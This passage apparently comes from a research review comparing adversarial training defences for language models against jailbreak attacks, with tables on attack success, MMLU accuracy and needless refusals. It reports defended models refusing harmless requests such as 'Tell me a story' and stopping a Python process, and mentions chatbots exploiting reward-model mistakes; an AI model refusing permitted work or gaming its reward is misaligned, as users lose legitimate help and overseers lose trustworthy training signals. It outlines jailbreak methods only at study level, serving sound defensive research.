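| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 97.5% → 65% | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 97.5% → 90% | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 100% → 100% | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
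| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 100% → 99% | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 97.5% → 95% | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

MMLU accuracy fell in every case, by up to 3.6 points. Robustness to continuous changes carried over well to added strings but unevenly to rewording. For Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT, it did not carry over to rewording at all.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under added strings. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four models.

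The benchmark scores understate how much adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and adversarially trained models refuse more often when it is present. With the template, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused 308, while the original Zephyr refused none.

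The R2D2 model also answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse requests phrased in a certain style. Training it on real altered text evidently did not prevent needless refusals.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained two models with CAPO's objective but without the attack, which separates the attack's effect from that of the rest of the training. For Gemma, accuracy on the harder ARC science questions rose by 10.7 points without the attack and fell by 4.4 with it. For Phi-3-Mini, it fell by 5.9 points without the attack and 5.3 with it. The attack therefore seems to have lowered Gemma's accuracy and made little difference to Phi-3-Mini's, but a gain of ten points from a few rounds of safety training suggests that the measure is unstable.

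### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the signals inside the network as well as, or instead of, the embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that inner layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them should act more directly on whatever produces the unwanted behaviour. For Llama 2, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to make a harmful reply more likely, and trained the model to refuse anyway.

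The experiments with Llama 3 8B include a control model that received refusal training without perturbation. Its MMLU accuracy was 63.9%, against 63.8% for the original model. Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and hidden layers lowered accuracy to 61.3%. The drop is nearly three standard errors over three runs, so the perturbation, rather than the refusal training itself, probably caused the loss here.

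The perturbations also improved robustness to altered text. Attacks that added strings succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after plain refusal training and 0.9% after latent training. Attacks that reworded the text succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively.

Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no needless refusals. The model answered 99.8% of benign requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. Hu and colleagues later tested the released model on XSTest, whose safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They found that latent training lowered the share of these prompts answered from 66.0% to 44.4%. The apparent increase in needless refusals depends heavily on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

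### Covering more ways of asking

An embedding attack searches the space immediately around each training prompt, but the same request in quite different words may lie far away. The gap argument holds that the gaps between texts keep smoothing around one text from affecting others. If so, they should also limit how far robustness spreads.

Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training to cover the distant versions. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given a reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts that might lead to the harmful reply and kept the 16 most effective. They then ran embedding attacks on those prompts, limiting the size of the perturbation only through the number of steps. A penalty kept the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

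The table compares their method with earlier ones on Llama 3 8B. "Natural prompts" are fresh prompts from the diffusion model. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Training | Added strings succeed | Natural prompts succeed | MMLU | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 63.8 | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 4% | 88% | 63.7 | 46.4% |
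| Latent | 9% | 94% | 61.9 | 44.4% |
| Embedding attacks and altered text (MixAT) | 4% | 77% | 61.2 | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 23% | 64.4 | 53.6% |
| Distributional | 8% | 32% | 63.9 | 46.4% |

CAT and latent training gave strong protection against added strings but almost none against natural prompts. Training on generated prompts alone had roughly the reverse effect. After this training, an attack that repeatedly tries small random edits still succeeded on 88% of behaviours, compared with none after distributional training.

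In the row without embedding attacks, training on generated prompts alone lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the embedding attack lowered it by another 7.2 points, which is 18 more refusals on a test of 250 prompts. Most of the loss therefore came from teaching the model to refuse, and about a third came from the continuous perturbation.

A model trained only on generated prompts scored 0.6 points higher on MMLU than the original model. This slightly supports the practice argument, since the prompts are text that people might write. However, a gain this small could be due to chance, and the same model refused far more harmless requests.

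Using more generated prompts did not increase over-refusal. As the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed around 40%.

### Learning from the model's own replies

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, changed what the model learns from an attack. The methods above mostly train towards a prescribed refusal. In self-distillation, the model learns instead from a frozen copy of itself:

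1. Several attacks alter the text of harmful requests until the current model complies with some of them.
2. The model, as the student, writes a reply to an altered request.
3. The frozen copy, as the teacher, receives the original request, which it would normally refuse. At each token of the student's reply, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. If a separate judging model rates the reply as harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

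The student therefore also learns to stop after it has begun to comply. This training alters only the text, not the embeddings. The two models also answer ordinary requests, and a second loss, the benign anchor, penalises any difference between them on these requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions. They used five kinds of attack, and the table records a success if any of them broke the model's refusal. Hu and colleagues used different attacks and judged the results differently, so the two sets of scores for the same model differ.

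| Model | Training | Any attack succeeds | MMLU | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 78.9 | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distributional | 44% | 77.3 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-distillation | 14% | 78.2 | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Both | 1% | 75.5 | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 63.8 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent | 96% | 61.9 | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distributional | 47% | 63.1 | 42.4% |
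| Llama 3 8B | Self-distillation | 8% | 63.3 | 44.0% |

Self-distillation lowered MMLU scores by less than a point, but the number of harmless prompts Qwen answered fell from 210 to 78 out of 250. Its refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts with an innocent second meaning, and from 4% to 64% on figurative language. In one reply, it called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so.

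These mistakes resemble the effect of overly wide margins in image classifiers, because harmless requests that share words with harmful ones end up on the wrong side of the boundary. The resemblance is only suggestive, since nobody has measured the distances involved.

A fixed refusal sentence is not the main cause of the needless refusals. After distributional training, Qwen gave the same reply to harmful requests in 99.7% of 100,000 samples. After self-distillation, nearly every reply was different, yet the model refused more harmless prompts than it did after distributional training.

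The loss on ordinary inputs strongly affects how often the model answers harmless prompts. After one round of self-distillation, Llama 3 answered 75.6% of them when training included this loss and none when it didn't. In a parallel test that trained the model on prescribed refusals, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%. Unaltered images served a similar purpose in the experiments where adversarial training improved image classifiers.

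### Models that score text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three models that give text a numerical score. A BERT-base retriever finds passages that match a search query, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker puts those passages in a better order, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reward model rates a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can learn from the ratings.

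Failure is easier to define for these models than for a chatbot. They fail when an edit moves an irrelevant passage above a relevant one or a rejected answer above a preferred one.

The researchers compared five kinds of altered input. They made typing errors and other crude slips, swapped tokens using gradients, perturbed embeddings, inserted unrelated content and paraphrased the text. For most of the text edits, they kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty whenever the altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

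$$\text{penalty} = w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. An edit that lowers the score adds no penalty. For embeddings, the training objective was the ordinary loss plus the loss after a one-step attack, much like that of Miyato and colleagues.

The table gives performance on unaltered test data. For the retriever and reranker, the score measures how well the ten top-ranked passages match people's judgements of relevance, averaged over 12 datasets. The reward model's score is its average accuracy on two tests of choosing the better answer. The combined method leaves out paraphrases.

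| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Typing errors | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Token swaps | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Embedding perturbations | 58.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Inserted content | 57.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 57.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Scores rose in ten of the 18 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in five. Four of the five declines were in the reward model, but the combined method raised the accuracy of a larger, 8-billion-parameter reward model from 66.9% to 67.8%.

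Tamber and colleagues describe the training as "frequently win-win", which fits the retriever and reranker best. They chose the medium strength shown here to minimise the loss on unaltered development data, so part of the improvement in that loss comes from the selection itself, and the test scores are better evidence.

Embedding perturbations did better than token swaps on unaltered text, as they had with BERT classifiers. The reranker's scores rose on 11 of the 12 datasets. The average gain was 0.8 points on the five datasets from the same sources as the training data and 0.6 on the other seven, so the reranker improved on familiar text as well.

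Stronger adversarial training could still hurt performance. Quadrupling the retriever's embedding budget lowered its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to 42.5, nine points below its score with ordinary training.

### Robustness that did not carry over

The same study tested each model against types of changes it had not been trained on. For the reranker, the first three columns show the average number of edits an attacker needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score.

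| Training | Typing errors | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence raises score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Typing errors | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training with embedding perturbations made the reranker somewhat harder to fool with typing errors and token swaps, but it barely helped against plausible word swaps or inserted sentences. Training with a stronger embedding attack raised the success rate of inserting a copy of the search query from 3.1% to 4.9%. Training on inserted content nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits.

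The pattern was different for the reward model. Training on inserted content raised the number of typing errors needed from 98 to 163, a larger increase than training on embedding perturbations produced. How robustness carries over evidently depends on the task or the network as well as the kind of change.

The more robust reward models were also more useful in training chatbots, which can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. A judging model compared answers from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained with the medium-strength combined reward model won 46.1% of comparisons, the version trained with the ordinary reward model won 39.9%, and the rest were ties.

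### Discrete inputs with and without a cost

Chat models and scoring models use the same kinds of tokens and embedding layers. Embedding perturbations raised the reranker's scores but lowered Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, so discrete inputs alone are not enough for adversarial training to help.

Learning to refuse, rather than the perturbation, accounts for much of the usefulness that chat models lose on harmless requests, and a supporter of the discrete-input explanation could cite this in its defense. But comparisons that kept the refusals and changed only the perturbation still found a further loss for Llama 3 on both MMLU and XSTest. Models trained with R2D2 and self-distillation, which use altered text, also refused many harmless requests, so the problem doesn't arise only because perturbed embeddings match no text.

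The choice of attack strength may explain part of the difference, as in the comparison of images with text, because Tamber and colleagues tuned it for performance on unaltered text, while people building a defence tune it for robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings. The results ranged from a model slightly more accurate than the original on MMLU, but less robust, to a highly robust model that was no longer useful. Larger perturbations generally increased robustness and reduced accuracy, as they do in image classifiers.
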